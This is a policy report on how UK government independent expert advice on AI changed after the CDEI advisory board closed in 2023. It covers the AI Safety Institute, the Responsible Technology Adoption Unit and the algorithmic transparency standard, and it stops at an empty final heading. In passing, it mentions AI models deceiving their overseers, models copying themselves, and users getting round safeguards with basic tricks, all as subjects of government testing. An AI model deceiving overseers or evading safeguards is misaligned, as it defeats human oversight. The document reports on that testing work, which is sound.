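# After the CDEI Advisory Board: independent expert advice on AI in the UK government, 2023 to 2026

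## The advisory board and its closure in September 2023

The UK government set up the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) in 2018 to work on the trustworthy use of data and artificial intelligence (AI), and appointed a board of outside experts to advise it. The board closed on 9 September 2023, but CDEI continued within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ministers had created earlier that year. Two days earlier, the government had named a different group of advisers for its Frontier AI Taskforce, a new team that studied risks from the most capable AI models. Whether the UK lost its independent expert advice on AI, moved it elsewhere or replaced it with a different kind of advice depends on what the board did and what took its place.

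### What CDEI was for

The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS), CDEI's first parent department, gave it three functions in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2018), the government's response to a public consultation. CDEI would look for gaps in the rules on data and AI, work out best practice, and advise ministers on where to act. It would not be a regulator. It began as an advisory committee of DCMS, staffed by the department's civil servants, rather than as a separate organisation.

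DCMS described this as a temporary arrangement. It committed to putting CDEI on a statutory footing, meaning that an Act of Parliament would establish the body and ministers could not simply dissolve it. Until then, ministers would answer CDEI's main recommendations within six months and lay its annual report before Parliament. The minister Margot James told Parliament that the government intended CDEI "to be totally independent of the Government in due course".

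The legislation never came. A former senior CDEI official, speaking anonymously, later told Recorded Future's news site The Record that CDEI's future status was an open question when it was founded (*British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*). It might get a statutory footing or become an arm's-length body, which runs itself at some distance from ministers, and "the assumption was that was where we were headed". John Whittingdale, then a DCMS minister, dropped the plan in a written statement of 10 September 2021, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. He judged CDEI's committee status "adequate", ended the requirement to report to Parliament separately from DCMS, and made it CDEI's main job to put the government's own data and AI policy into practice.

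CDEI had always legally been part of government, and the board's departing chair, Edwina Dunn, was already calling it "a key part of DCMS" in January 2023. The Record treats the move into DSIT in early 2023 as the point when CDEI became fully part of government, but the 2021 statement did more to settle its status.

### The board at work

The government announced the first board in November 2018, after an open competition, in a press release headed *Stellar new board appointed to lead world-first Centre for Data Ethics*. Its chair, Roger Taylor, was accountable to the Secretary of State for the whole Centre's performance. The board that closed in 2023 had a narrower role. Under its terms of reference, *Advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation* (2021), members advised on CDEI's projects and helped it choose among them. They were not responsible for its budget or daily running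 and did not sign off its publications.

DCMS named twelve members of this second board on the day of Whittingdale's statement. CDEI introduced them in a blog post, *Enabling trustworthy innovation to thrive in the UK* (2021), as a mix of industry leaders, technical specialists, lawyers and people from public services and charities. Dunn, a founder of the data company Dunnhumby, was interim chair. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had joined by January 2022 and replaced her as interim chair a year later. The board never had a permanent chair. Dunn and three others who had served since 2018 last appear in CDEI's minutes for October 2022, and a fifth member had left by June 2023.

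That left eight members, whose biographies CDEI kept on a page headed *Advisory Board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*. They were Lawrence; Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics; Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic; Eddie Copeland, who ran a technology office for London's boroughs; Martin Hosken of the software company VMware; James Plunkett of the charity Citizens Advice; Marion Oswald, a legal academic who chaired a police data ethics committee in the West Midlands; and Mimi Zou, also a legal academic.

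The board met eight times, and CDEI published a summary of each meeting, starting with *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation Minutes* (2021). Mostly, staff described a project and members told them what they thought was missing. In January 2022, according to that month's minutes, members warned that new technology can make inequalities in a local area worse, and they urged CDEI to talk to people on the front line. In April they advised it to study cases in which AI had failed in use. They also said, according to the April minutes, that explaining a particular use of AI in detail raises public trust considerably but is hard to do on a large scale.

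By March 2023, according to the minutes, CDEI was trying to build demand for AI assurance, which means measuring and testing whether an AI system deserves trust. It expected regulation to drive that demand. Board members objected that people's need for redress might also matter. They also wanted the government to use its buying power to spread the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS), a format for public bodies to publish which algorithmic tools they use and how. In June 2023 the board discussed large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, and how to monitor AI where no regulator had clear oversight.

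These minutes are short summaries by CDEI's own secretariat and are a better guide to what members raised than to what came of it. One piece of advice was followed by related work. In March 2023, members said that a planned project on demographic data should concentrate on bias and on a real-world problem. By September, CDEI was about to launch the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a grant competition for ways of tackling bias in AI systems. The minutes don't show whether the members' advice led to the competition.

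Five features of this board make it possible to compare it with later bodies:

- It had a standing membership. The same named people met every few months and could return to a subject.
- Members came through open public appointment. DCMS ran an open recruitment campaign, though the Secretary of State made the appointments.
- They came from outside government, and sat in a personal and paid capacity.
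- CDEI published minutes of the meetings, and its terms of reference also required a public register of members' interests.
- The remit covered everyday uses of AI. In 2021 CDEI was working with Police Scotland on data-driven policing, with a recruitment trade body on hiring tools, and with the Department for Education on data analytics in children's social care.

None of this gave the board power. Nothing in its terms obliged ministers to follow its advice or to answer it.

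### How the board closed

The end came in steps, and the public saw few of them at the time:

- January 2023: Dunn announced in *Reflections from the CDEI Advisory Board* (2023) that Lawrence would chair the board "on an interim basis until September 2023".
- Around August: members learned that the board would end. The date comes from an anonymous member, who gave it to The Record and also to Computer Weekly, for *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board*.
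- 5 September: the board held its last meeting. Whittingdale, who had announced its appointment two years earlier, attended as a minister and thanked the members.
- 9 September: the board closed. The government put a notice on the board's web page but, as The Record found, did so in a way that sent no email alert to subscribers.
- 26 September: CDEI thanked the board in a blog post, *Championing responsible innovation* (2023), with reflections from four members. CDEI wrote that the members' terms "have now ended". Oswald, in her contribution, wrote of "the disbanding of the Advisory Board".
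- Late September: the closure became news. The Record broke the story, probably just before the blog post, since it placed a parliamentary hearing of 12 September in the previous week. Computer Weekly and others followed.
- 12 October: CDEI added the minutes of the last meeting to its online index of board papers.
- 17 October: Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI, answered a question in the House of Lords about the board's status.

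The board's final advice became public more than five weeks after its meeting on 5 September 2023, when the board no longer existed. The advice bears on the argument over the closure because members had used the meeting to question the government's direction. The UK was to host the first AI Safety Summit, an international meeting, that November. According to CDEI's minutes, members told staff that the term "AI safety" was ambiguous and needed a clear definition. Staff replied that for the summit and the Taskforce, "safety" meant long-term risks from frontier AI. Members raised the point again with Whittingdale and warned him that this framing might divide the wider AI community.

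Members were also worried about CDEI itself. Its staff were by then helping with the summit, a new AI prize and the government's reply to a Lords inquiry. Members feared that this "surge" would leave too few people working on algorithmic transparency, and argued for keeping up momentum on it. They also asked the minister how CDEI's work would keep its support when the department had competing AI priorities. The minutes record that he thanked them for the feedback, but do not record an answer to the question.

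### The dispute over the closure

Lawrence told The Record that nobody had discussed the decision with him beforehand and that he had "strong suspicions" about it, which the article does not spell out. He had already shown irritation in public on 12 September, three days after the closure, when he gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee alongside Ian Hogarth, the Taskforce's chair (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Hogarth described how little AI expertise he had found in the department. Lawrence said this made him feel "a little annoyed", as he had been working with government for seven years.

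The anonymous member saw a difference of subject. The Taskforce cared about generative AI and long-term national security, the member told The Record, whereas CDEI dealt with "actual tools that are being used". To Computer Weekly the member suggested that future risks were the easier topic for a government, since current uses oblige it to look closely at its own policies. The former senior official's complaint went back further. By the time CDEI was on its fourth prime minister and seventh secretary of state, ministers "weren't invested in what we were doing". (Computer Weekly attributes some of the official's words to the board member. The Record did the interview, so its attribution is the safer one.)

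Critics outside the board saw the closure as a sign that the government lacked direction. Natalie Cramp, chief executive of the data company Profusion, told The Next Web that the government had no coherent strategy on data and AI (*UK quietly dismisses independent AI advisory board, alarming tech sector*, 2023). She added in *Government sacking independent AI advisors* (Horton, 2023) that data ethics is broader than AI, and asked how the government would make progress on it without the board.

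A DSIT spokesperson told both The Record and Computer Weekly that the board had served for a fixed term and that CDEI was now drawing on a broader group of experts, including former members, "beyond a formal Board structure". Camrose (2023) told the Lords much the same in *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation*.

The two sides agree that the members' terms were fixed and ran out in September 2023, and that DSIT chose not to have another board. The dates support the government's account. The board closed one day short of two years after DCMS announced the appointments, so "Sacks", in The Record's headline, is too strong. But the expiry of the terms explains only the timing. Under the terms of reference, a one-year extension was possible and members were expected to serve up to two terms. Ministers had also kept on four members of the 2018 board in 2021. The anonymous member was right that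 "there was certainly an option for the board to continue", and neither the spokesperson nor Camrose explained why DSIT had not taken it up.

The critics' explanation, that frontier AI had crowded out everyday uses, fits the timing and the worries of 5 September. But only Lawrence, one anonymous member and one former official gave direct testimony for it. The four members who wrote for CDEI's blog, including Lawrence, praised its staff and their work.

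### The AI Council and the pool of experts

The AI Council had also closed that summer, which suggests that DSIT was changing how it took advice in general. The Council, a committee of 19 people from industry, universities and the public sector, had advised ministers on AI policy since 2019 and met for the last time on 21 June 2023. DSIT announced the closure in *AI Council* (2023) on 7 July, and gave the same reasons it later gave for the CDEI board: members' terms were ending, and "a wider group of expert advisers" would follow. Lawrence sat on both the Council and the CDEI board. Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who had also been on the Council, told the Communications and Digital Committee on 17 October, "There is no independent advisory board taking this issue to government at the moment." By "this issue" she meant national AI strategy as a whole, and she wanted a council back to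 hold the government to account for it. The Taskforce had its own advisers, but she considered its focus very narrow.

The minutes of that last meeting contain the fullest description of the new arrangement (AI Council, 2023). A DSIT director explained that the department would ask experts from across the technology world to advise it on AI and other subjects "on an ad hoc basis", and would invite Council members to be among them. Members replied that the new structure should provide "critical challenge" and a range of viewpoints. The CDEI board heard a similar plan in August, under which officials would contact a suitable person from a pool of experts when a project needed advice.

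It is unclear how far the pool ever worked. On 26 October 2023, four months after the Council's last meeting, the minister Paul Scully was still saying in a Commons answer that DSIT "will be establishing" the group (*AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce*, 2023). Ministers were also vague about who would be in it. Camrose spoke of expertise "from across the Department", which could equally mean civil servants or outsiders. In these statements, the government did not name any members, describe how it would choose them or promise to publish their advice. Of the board's five features, the pool offered outside expertise, at least in part, and could in principle have covered everyday uses of AI. But it had no standing membership that met as a group, and The Record reported that its members, unlike the board's, did not go through the public appointments process.

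DSIT eventually launched a formal network of this sort, the College of Experts, in June 2026. It chose about 70 specialists from nearly 1,200 applicants, and they volunteer up to five days a year (LSE, 2026). LSE's announcement does not connect the College with the 2023 pool.

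## The Frontier AI Taskforce and the AI Safety Institute, 2023 to early 2025

DSIT was hiring AI researchers as staff while ministers were still promising a pool of experts. Rishi Sunak's government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 with £100 million of funding, according to Computer Weekly's *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*. Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, became its chair in June, and it was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September.

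### A research team inside the department

The Taskforce was to test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone mount a cyber or biological attack. The companies that built these models already ran their own tests. Hogarth told the Communications and Digital Committee that OpenAI had made "a really earnest effort" to assess its GPT-4 model, but that the government could not keep relying on such efforts. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that "a neutral third party" should develop the tests, because otherwise companies would be "marking their own homework".

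"Neutral" here meant independent of the companies, not of ministers. The Taskforce was part of DSIT, whose top civil servant was responsible for the Taskforce's spending and whose ministers answered for it in Parliament. Hogarth reported jointly to the Prime Minister and the DSIT Secretary of State, a more direct reporting line to the top of government than CDEI's board ever had.

Most of the early effort went into recruitment. Hogarth wrote in the progress report that he had found one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Rajkumar had paused his PhD to join. Eleven weeks later the team had more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience. Hogarth told the Lords that this came to ten people, and that he was competing with private employers who offered ten times the pay. Yarin Gal, who led a machine-learning group at Oxford, was to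 be research director while keeping his university post. Hogarth (2023) wrote in his second progress report that by the end of October the team had tripled its capacity and had 150 years of combined experience.

The Taskforce also named outside partners. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had tested OpenAI and Anthropic systems for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help. Trail of Bits, a security firm, would work on cyber risks, and the Center for AI Safety would help reach the wider scientific community. The Taskforce planned to work with RAND and Redwood Research too. The Collective Intelligence Project, which designs new ways of governing technology, lent its two founders to develop "social evaluations" of frontier models. The Taskforce brought in these partners to help with its research programme rather than to question government policy.

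### The seven advisers

The progress report of 7 September also introduced an "expert advisory board", later called the External Advisory Board. Its first members were:

- Yoshua Bengio, a Montréal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for work on deep learning.
- Paul Christiano, co-founder of the Alignment Research Centre. He had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, for language models.
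- Matt Collins, the UK's Deputy National Security Adviser for Intelligence, Defence and Security.
- Anne Keast-Butler, director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.
- Alex van Someren, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security and a former venture capital investor.
- Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising GP who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges.
- Matt Clifford, the vice chair, who had co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First. He was also the Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit and chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research.

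Of the seven members, Collins, Keast-Butler and van Someren were serving officials, and Clifford held two other government roles. Only Bengio, Christiano and Stokes-Lampard came from outside government, and by November the government had commissioned Bengio to chair an international report on AI safety.

Baroness Harding, a member of the Lords committee, pointed out to Hogarth on 12 September that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. He asked for patience, promised more members and said Stokes-Lampard could speak for patients and front-line staff. He called the order of work "a sequencing challenge" and said national security came first because the possible harm was greatest there. Harding was not fully persuaded. She said Hogarth seemed to be building a single-discipline team, when good science tends to happen where disciplines meet. Eight months later, the AI Safety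 Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) mentioned "other specialists" on the board, but the three members it named, Bengio, Keast-Butler and Collins, had all been there from the start.

Set against the five features of CDEI's board, the new one looks like this:

| Feature | CDEI Advisory Board | Taskforce's advisory board |
|---|---|---|
| Standing membership | Yes, with eight recorded meetings | Named members, but no public record of meetings |
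| Appointment | Open recruitment, with the final choice made by ministers | Names announced with no account of the selection |
| Independence from government | Members from outside, serving in a personal and paid capacity | Three of the seven from outside |
| Openness | Published minutes, terms of reference and register of interests | No published minutes or terms of reference |
| Everyday uses of AI | At the centre of the remit | At the edge of a remit built around frontier models |

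The board's end date, if it has one, does not appear to be public either. Secrecy is partly understandable given that the head of GCHQ takes part. But the Ministry of Defence has had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel since 2021, with members from defence, universities, industry and civil society, and it publishes the panel's terms of reference, membership and minutes. That panel is not fully independent, since a senior official chairs it, but its example suggests that a board dealing with security could have published more.

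### The AI Safety Institute

On 2 November 2023, as the Bletchley Park summit ended, the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described this as putting the Taskforce "on a permanent footing". Hogarth stayed on as chair, and the advisory board now advised AISI. Funding was to continue at its 2024–25 level every year until the end of the decade, provided AISI could show that it still needed the money. UK Parliament (2024), summarising a later Lords report, put the total at £400 million.

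On paper the remit became broader. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out four areas for testing:

- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model could help someone to carry out a cyberattack, obtain weapons or run a disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts, including biased outputs, discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to trust in institutions.
- System safety and security: how easily a determined user could get round a model's safeguards.
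- Loss of control, for instance through a model's ability to deceive the people overseeing it.

DSIT also defined "AI safety" as understanding and preventing many kinds of harm, including social and economic ones. This definition largely addressed the CDEI board's complaint about the word "safety", although there is no evidence that the complaint influenced it. DSIT expected AISI's work on societal impacts to build on research by CDEI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies the effects of data and AI on society.

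AISI would still mainly test the technology itself. Its focus was the most advanced AI, though it could take on a specialised system if it had "high potential for harm". The everyday tools that CDEI's board had dealt with were often far simpler than a frontier model. The Taskforce had also been responsible for finding new uses for AI in the public sector, and that work stayed in DSIT as a policy function rather than moving to AISI.

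In October 2023 the Taskforce announced one former member of CDEI's board, Rumman Chowdhury, as a research director. The trade body techUK (2024) described her as an expert in evaluating social harms from frontier models. By February 2024 she was no longer going to take up the role. Hogarth (2024) wrote in *AI Safety Institute* that they had agreed to find "other ways of collaborating", partly so that she could continue with other projects. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, joined as research director to lead the work on societal impacts.

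AISI now had 23 technical researchers and more than 20 partner organisations, and had begun testing companies' models before release. By May 2024 it had over 30 researchers and had published its first technical results, from tests of publicly available models. The tests covered cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomous action and the strength of safeguards, but not societal impacts. They found that even basic tricks could get round the safeguards.

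### From "safety" to "security"

Labour won the general election in July 2024. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, its technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute the AI Security Institute. He explained the change ten days later in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI "will not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, and it gained a team working with the Home Office on criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He kept one long-term risk in view, that AI models might become dangerous without anyone misusing them.

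Kyle told Onwurah that the rest of DSIT was responsible for bias, through the Fairness Innovation Challenge and the department's work on AI assurance. This returned responsibility to CDEI's old programmes, a month after DSIT had split up the unit that ran them.

It is hard to tell how much this changed in practice. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wanted AISI to promote the adoption of AI instead, thought the new name achieved little. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* (2025), the think tank's policy head, Ayesha Bhatti, noted that AISI would no longer commit to considering bias or disinformation, but argued that its focus "has always been primarily on extreme risks". The results of May 2024 support her. But AISI had also appointed a research director for societal impacts, so its commitment had gone beyond a policy paper. Either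 way, the commitment DSIT had presented to Parliament in November 2023 was gone fifteen months later.

Kyle did not mention the advisory board in his letter. In February 2025, DSIT's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* still listed Clifford's membership as "Ongoing". ARIA's *Register of Board, Committee Member + Programme Directors Interests* (2026) listed him as vice chair in January 2026, but it used AISI's old name, so the entry may have been out of date. There is little evidence of what the board did, and none that anyone formally closed it.

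### Investments and access

When the government closed the AI Council in July 2023, DSIT wrote that its planned group of experts would "complement" the Taskforce, which it did not describe as a replacement for outside advice. But the group took longer to appear than the Taskforce, so for some time the Taskforce was the most visible source of AI expertise in government. Its prominence made two doubts about its independence from the AI industry more serious.

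The first was about Hogarth's investments in AI companies. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, asked him how he was managing the conflict of interest. He replied that he had gone through every investment with Sarah Munby, DSIT's permanent secretary, and was selling those that fell within the Taskforce's scope. He added that the job was unpaid, that selling had been "a reasonably expensive thing to do", and that he welcomed scrutiny. Stowell wrote to Munby on 22 September for details. Munby (2023) replied that she and Hogarth had signed a statement of the measures, but declined to publish it, as it was commercially sensitive.

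DSIT eventually published the main terms. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, as updated in February 2025, lists four of his holdings as directly in scope: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He sold the first three at their June 2023 value, so that he would not profit from events after his appointment, and arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also sold his stake in Faculty, an AI company that DSIT had judged out of scope. He kept his job at the investment firm Plural but stayed out of its decisions on companies within AISI's scope.

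These strict terms answer most of the worry about Hogarth personally, but the delay in publishing them is harder to defend. CDEI's board had also included someone with ties to an AI company, Jack Clark of Anthropic, but CDEI kept a public register of its members' interests. DSIT published Clifford's declaration only in October 2024, after a freedom of information request, as DSIT's *Response* (2024) records.

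Clifford's ties became a public controversy in September 2026, when he took a job with Anthropic that Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, called "a global lobbying role". The government was reportedly willing to let him stay on as chair of ARIA, but he resigned. In the committee's *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked ministers whether their rules were strict enough to catch such conflicts before they approved an appointment.

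The second doubt was about access. DSIT acknowledged at the start that AISI's research would "depend on access to frontier AI systems". Companies gave that access voluntarily, and Science in Parliament's *The UK AI Safety Summit a 'historic moment or largely symbolic* (2023) warned that such an arrangement might "lack any real teeth". In the same article, Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, argued that tech executives should be less prominent because their financial interests disqualify them from regulating themselves.

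Companies did give AISI access to their models. It tested at least one frontier model before release in its first year, and in May 2024 it reported "real engagement" from the leading developers. But AISI was not a regulator and had no say over whether a company released a model. It also could not promise to publish its findings. Asked how AISI would report to Parliament, Camrose (2024) answered in *Artificial Intelligence* that it would release findings where appropriate, after considering proprietary, sensitive and national security information. AISI also needed companies' goodwill, which gave it a reason to avoid embarrassing them. This was a weakness in its design, whether or not it affected AISI's judgement.

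The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) addressed both subjects in *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee thought the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety and warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. It wanted stronger governance and transparency measures in both DSIT and AISI, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Computer Weekly reported that the committee was also concerned that the perception of conflicts of interest among expert advisers was undermining confidence.

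### Staff or advisers

Hogarth began his case for in-house researchers by comparing AI with fertility treatment. He told the Lords that Britain had been able to regulate fertility treatment well because universities and public bodies understood the science, whereas the leading AI researchers had moved to private companies and taken their knowledge with them. Finding out whether a model makes cyberattacks easier requires working on the model directly, retraining it and seeing how far its abilities extend. Donelan (2023), in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, pointed out to the committee that some of that testing also requires secret information that only governments hold.

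A board that meets every few months cannot do any of this, and CDEI's members had no means of checking a company's claims about its model. AISI was a better source of advice on what AI systems can do than the board could have been.

Neil Lawrence, that board's last chair, supported the idea of a well-backed team but saw a drawback in how the government had set it up. He told the committee that a central group takes in specialist knowledge quickly but "really struggles to distribute that expertise" to the rest of the organisation. At Amazon, where he had worked, machine-learning specialists sat with the teams whose problems they were solving. He wondered why work on security risks was not in the Ministry of Defence. He also thought £100 million was a small sum for the attention it was getting, given that the national research funding body was spending about £7 billion a year. He told The Record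 more bluntly that even someone who accepts the idea of human-level AI still has to ask what, pragmatically, to do about it now.

Lawrence objected to the government's choice of which problems to study, and in-house researchers are badly placed to dispute that choice in public. AISI reported to the Secretary of State, so Kyle could remove bias from its focus with a speech and a letter. In the same letter he wrote that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models of every origin. AISI's staff may well have argued with him in private. CDEI's board could not have stopped him either, but its published minutes record its objections to the government's idea of safety. There is no public record of any AISI adviser objecting in February 2025.

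## CDEI as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, February 2024 to January 2025

CDEI continued for sixteen months after its advisory board closed, most of that time as the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. Its staff still worked on subjects that board members had pressed, including bias, algorithmic transparency and the everyday use of AI in public services, but they no longer had a standing group of outsiders to question them.

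### The new name

DSIT renamed CDEI the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (RTA) on 6 February 2024. On the same day it published its response to the consultation on its AI white paper, in which it had proposed leaving AI regulation to existing regulators. Michelle Donelan (2024), then technology secretary, told Parliament that the new name would "more accurately reflect its mission", which was to develop tools and techniques for the responsible adoption of AI in business and the public sector. She also dropped the name "Office for AI", which DSIT had used for its AI policy team, because AI had become central to the department's wider work.

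Neither Donelan's statement nor DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit* (2024) gave a reason for removing the word "ethics", though DSIT linked "adoption" to its mission to drive innovation and economic growth. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *This is not a drill*, thought the change arguably hinted at a more balanced approach to regulation, with more attention to safety. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* described it as a rebrand of the government's "data ethics hub", which would now help departments adopt automation and data tools. Under its new name, the unit still presented one of its main products as a way of dealing with "ethical risks".

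Ian Murray, by then a DSIT minister in the Labour government, told Parliament on 20 October 2025 that CDEI's remit had not changed with the rebrand, although its functions had evolved since 2018 (Murray 2025, *Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*). His answer is fair about the February 2024 rebrand, because the bigger change had come with Whittingdale's statement in 2021.

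CDEI had also lost a role it once expected to have. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the Prime Minister on ethical standards, said in its *AI follow up report* that the government had intended CDEI to take on "regulatory assurance" for AI, which broadly meant helping regulators and looking for gaps between them. DSIT told the committee that other central teams now had this role and that the renamed unit gave regulators "some support". Looking for gaps in the rules had been one of CDEI's original functions in 2018.

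The unit was small. Julia Lopez, then a DSIT minister, told the Commons on 7 March 2024 that it had 31 staff in post and was recruiting for eight more positions (*Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, 2024). Murray later said it had about 32.9 full-time equivalents at the end of the 2023–24 financial year. He gave no figure for the previous year because CDEI was still part of DCMS then, so it is unclear from the two answers whether the unit had grown or shrunk.

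In another answer on 7 March, Lopez ruled out an advisory board for the unit. She said that RTA was a directorate of DSIT and "as such" worked with experts across the field, including former board members, much as DSIT had promised when it closed the board. This was a weak reason, because CDEI had been part of a government department throughout the board's existence, and AISI, also part of DSIT, had an advisory board at the time.

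### Tools for people using AI

RTA mostly produced guidance for organisations that were building, buying or using AI. In March 2024 it put much of this into the Responsible AI Toolkit, an online collection that it planned to keep adding to. Slaughter and May found it rather light on content at first. It had three parts:

- Guidance on AI assurance, including advice for employers who use AI to filter CVs.
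- The ATRS, with instructions for public bodies on how to complete a record.
- Research on public attitudes, mainly an annual survey that tracked how people's views of data and AI were changing. Camrose said its findings would "continue to underpin" government policy.

The assurance work began with a 2021 plan to build an industry of firms that could test AI systems. CDEI had followed it with the Portfolio of AI Assurance Techniques, a set of case studies showing how organisations had tested real systems. RTA added an *Introduction to AI Assurance* in early 2024. The techniques it featured included the model card, a short standard description supplied with an AI model so that buyers know what the model is for and how it works.

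RTA's product for dealing with "ethical risks" was the Model for Responsible Innovation, a framework that project teams could apply while developing a system and again when deploying it. RTA also worked on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse or share data while revealing less of the personal information in it. With help from the data protection and equality regulators, RTA ran the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the competition on bias in AI. It offered up to £400,000 in grants, according to the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024).

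All this was practical help, mostly for organisations outside RTA rather than for ministers deciding policy. The attitudes survey came closest to outside advice because it gave ministers the public's views. But respondents could only answer officials' questions, whereas the board's members had been able to raise their own, as they did over the meaning of "AI safety".

### The transparency standard

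The ATRS is the easiest of these products to judge because anyone can count the published records. It is also the one whose progress had worried board members at their last meeting.

A public body completes a template for each tool, and the government publishes the record on GOV.UK. The Open Government Partnership's *Promoting Government Transparency of Algorithmic Tools in the United Kingdom* describes two tiers of information. The first briefly explains what the tool does and why the body uses it. The second covers the technical design, the data, how the body bought the tool, and the risks and what the body has done about them. In research for the standard, members of the public said they might not read the records themselves but wanted specialists to be able to scrutinise them.

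The records often cover mundane subjects. Those listed in the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) include a tool that helps decide which garages vehicle inspectors should visit, one that Camden Council uses to spot tenants falling behind on rent, and the Met Office's weather-forecasting supercomputer.

The ATRS was voluntary when it came out in November 2021. On 6 February 2024, in the white paper response that introduced the new name, the government announced that departments would have to use it. RTA and the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), then a Cabinet Office team, prepared for this with a searchable website and a revised template. They also invited teams to join "cohorts" that would write their records side by side over about nine weeks and publish them together (Responsible Technology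 Adoption Unit, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, 2024).

Detailed rules followed on 17 December 2024, in the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024):

- Organisations: the duty covers all ministerial and non-ministerial departments, and those arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public. Sixteen departments and the tax authority went first.
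- Tools: a body must publish a record if a tool deals directly with the public or has a significant influence on decisions that affect people. The use matters more than the technology. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record if archivists use it on old documents. It does need one if a department uses it on application forms, since misread handwriting could cost someone a service.
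- Stage: the duty starts when a body pilots a tool.
- Exemptions: officials should imagine that someone has asked for the full record under the Freedom of Information Act, and leave out only what they would refuse to release. If they would not even confirm that the tool exists, they publish nothing.

Councils and police forces fall outside the duty. In response to an information request, DSIT confirmed that police forces had submitted only two records. This is a large gap, given that CDEI had studied policing as one of the everyday uses of AI.

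Enforcement was light at first. Departments need central approval for larger digital projects, and when applying they had to explain how they were meeting the standard. But answering "no" did not lead to automatic rejection, according to the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025). HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025) records that by June 2025 officials were checking compliance for all digital spending above a certain size that involved AI. Under the December policy, public bodies were also asked to tell suppliers what transparency they expected when inviting bids. The CDEI board had recommended something similar in March 2023, though no document connects the two.

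The number of published records grew slowly and then quickly:

- March 2024: seven, according to Computer Weekly.
- January 2025: 33, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025).
- May 2025: 59, of which the Government Digital Service had added 53 in twelve months.
- July 2025: "over 70", in an answer to Parliament by the minister Feryal Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*.
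- April 2026: 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

*Public Sector* (Murray, 2025), an answer on 28 November 2025, gave the total as "over 36", about half of what Clark had reported in July. The figure was probably old or partial. It may have come from the Government Digital Service's post in May, which mentioned 36 records published "over the last few months".

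Parliament and its auditors criticised the early progress. A National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023, when the standard was still voluntary, found that only eight of 32 bodies already using AI were "always or usually compliant", Computer Weekly reported. In March 2025 the Public Accounts Committee, the group of MPs that examines government spending, concluded that slow progress on transparency and standards was putting public trust at risk. It asked DSIT to report back within six months on how well departments were complying.

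In its reply, which HM Treasury published that June, the government said DSIT would aim to publish records by the end of 2025 for every in-scope tool that departments had identified by March 2025. DSIT met that target, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. The Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* overstates the result by presenting it as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. The target left out arm's-length bodies and any tool identified after March, and it relied on departments to find their own tools.

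Still, this work did not lose momentum as the board had feared, at least in the long run. Most of the records appeared after DSIT had broken up the unit, once the duty had clear rules and MPs were asking about it. The Public Accounts Committee could also get a published government reply to each of its recommendations, which the CDEI board never could. But MPs and auditors mainly examine what government has already done, whereas the board could comment on a project while staff were still planning it.

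Publishing more records may not increase public trust. Gavin Freeguard of Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for the public to have a say over data, told the Open Government Partnership that he welcomed the standard but thought it was "not sufficient" to earn trust in the government's use of AI. The Government Digital Service lists an evaluation of the records' effect on public trust as completed in March 2026, but the listing does not include the findings.

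### The split of January 2025

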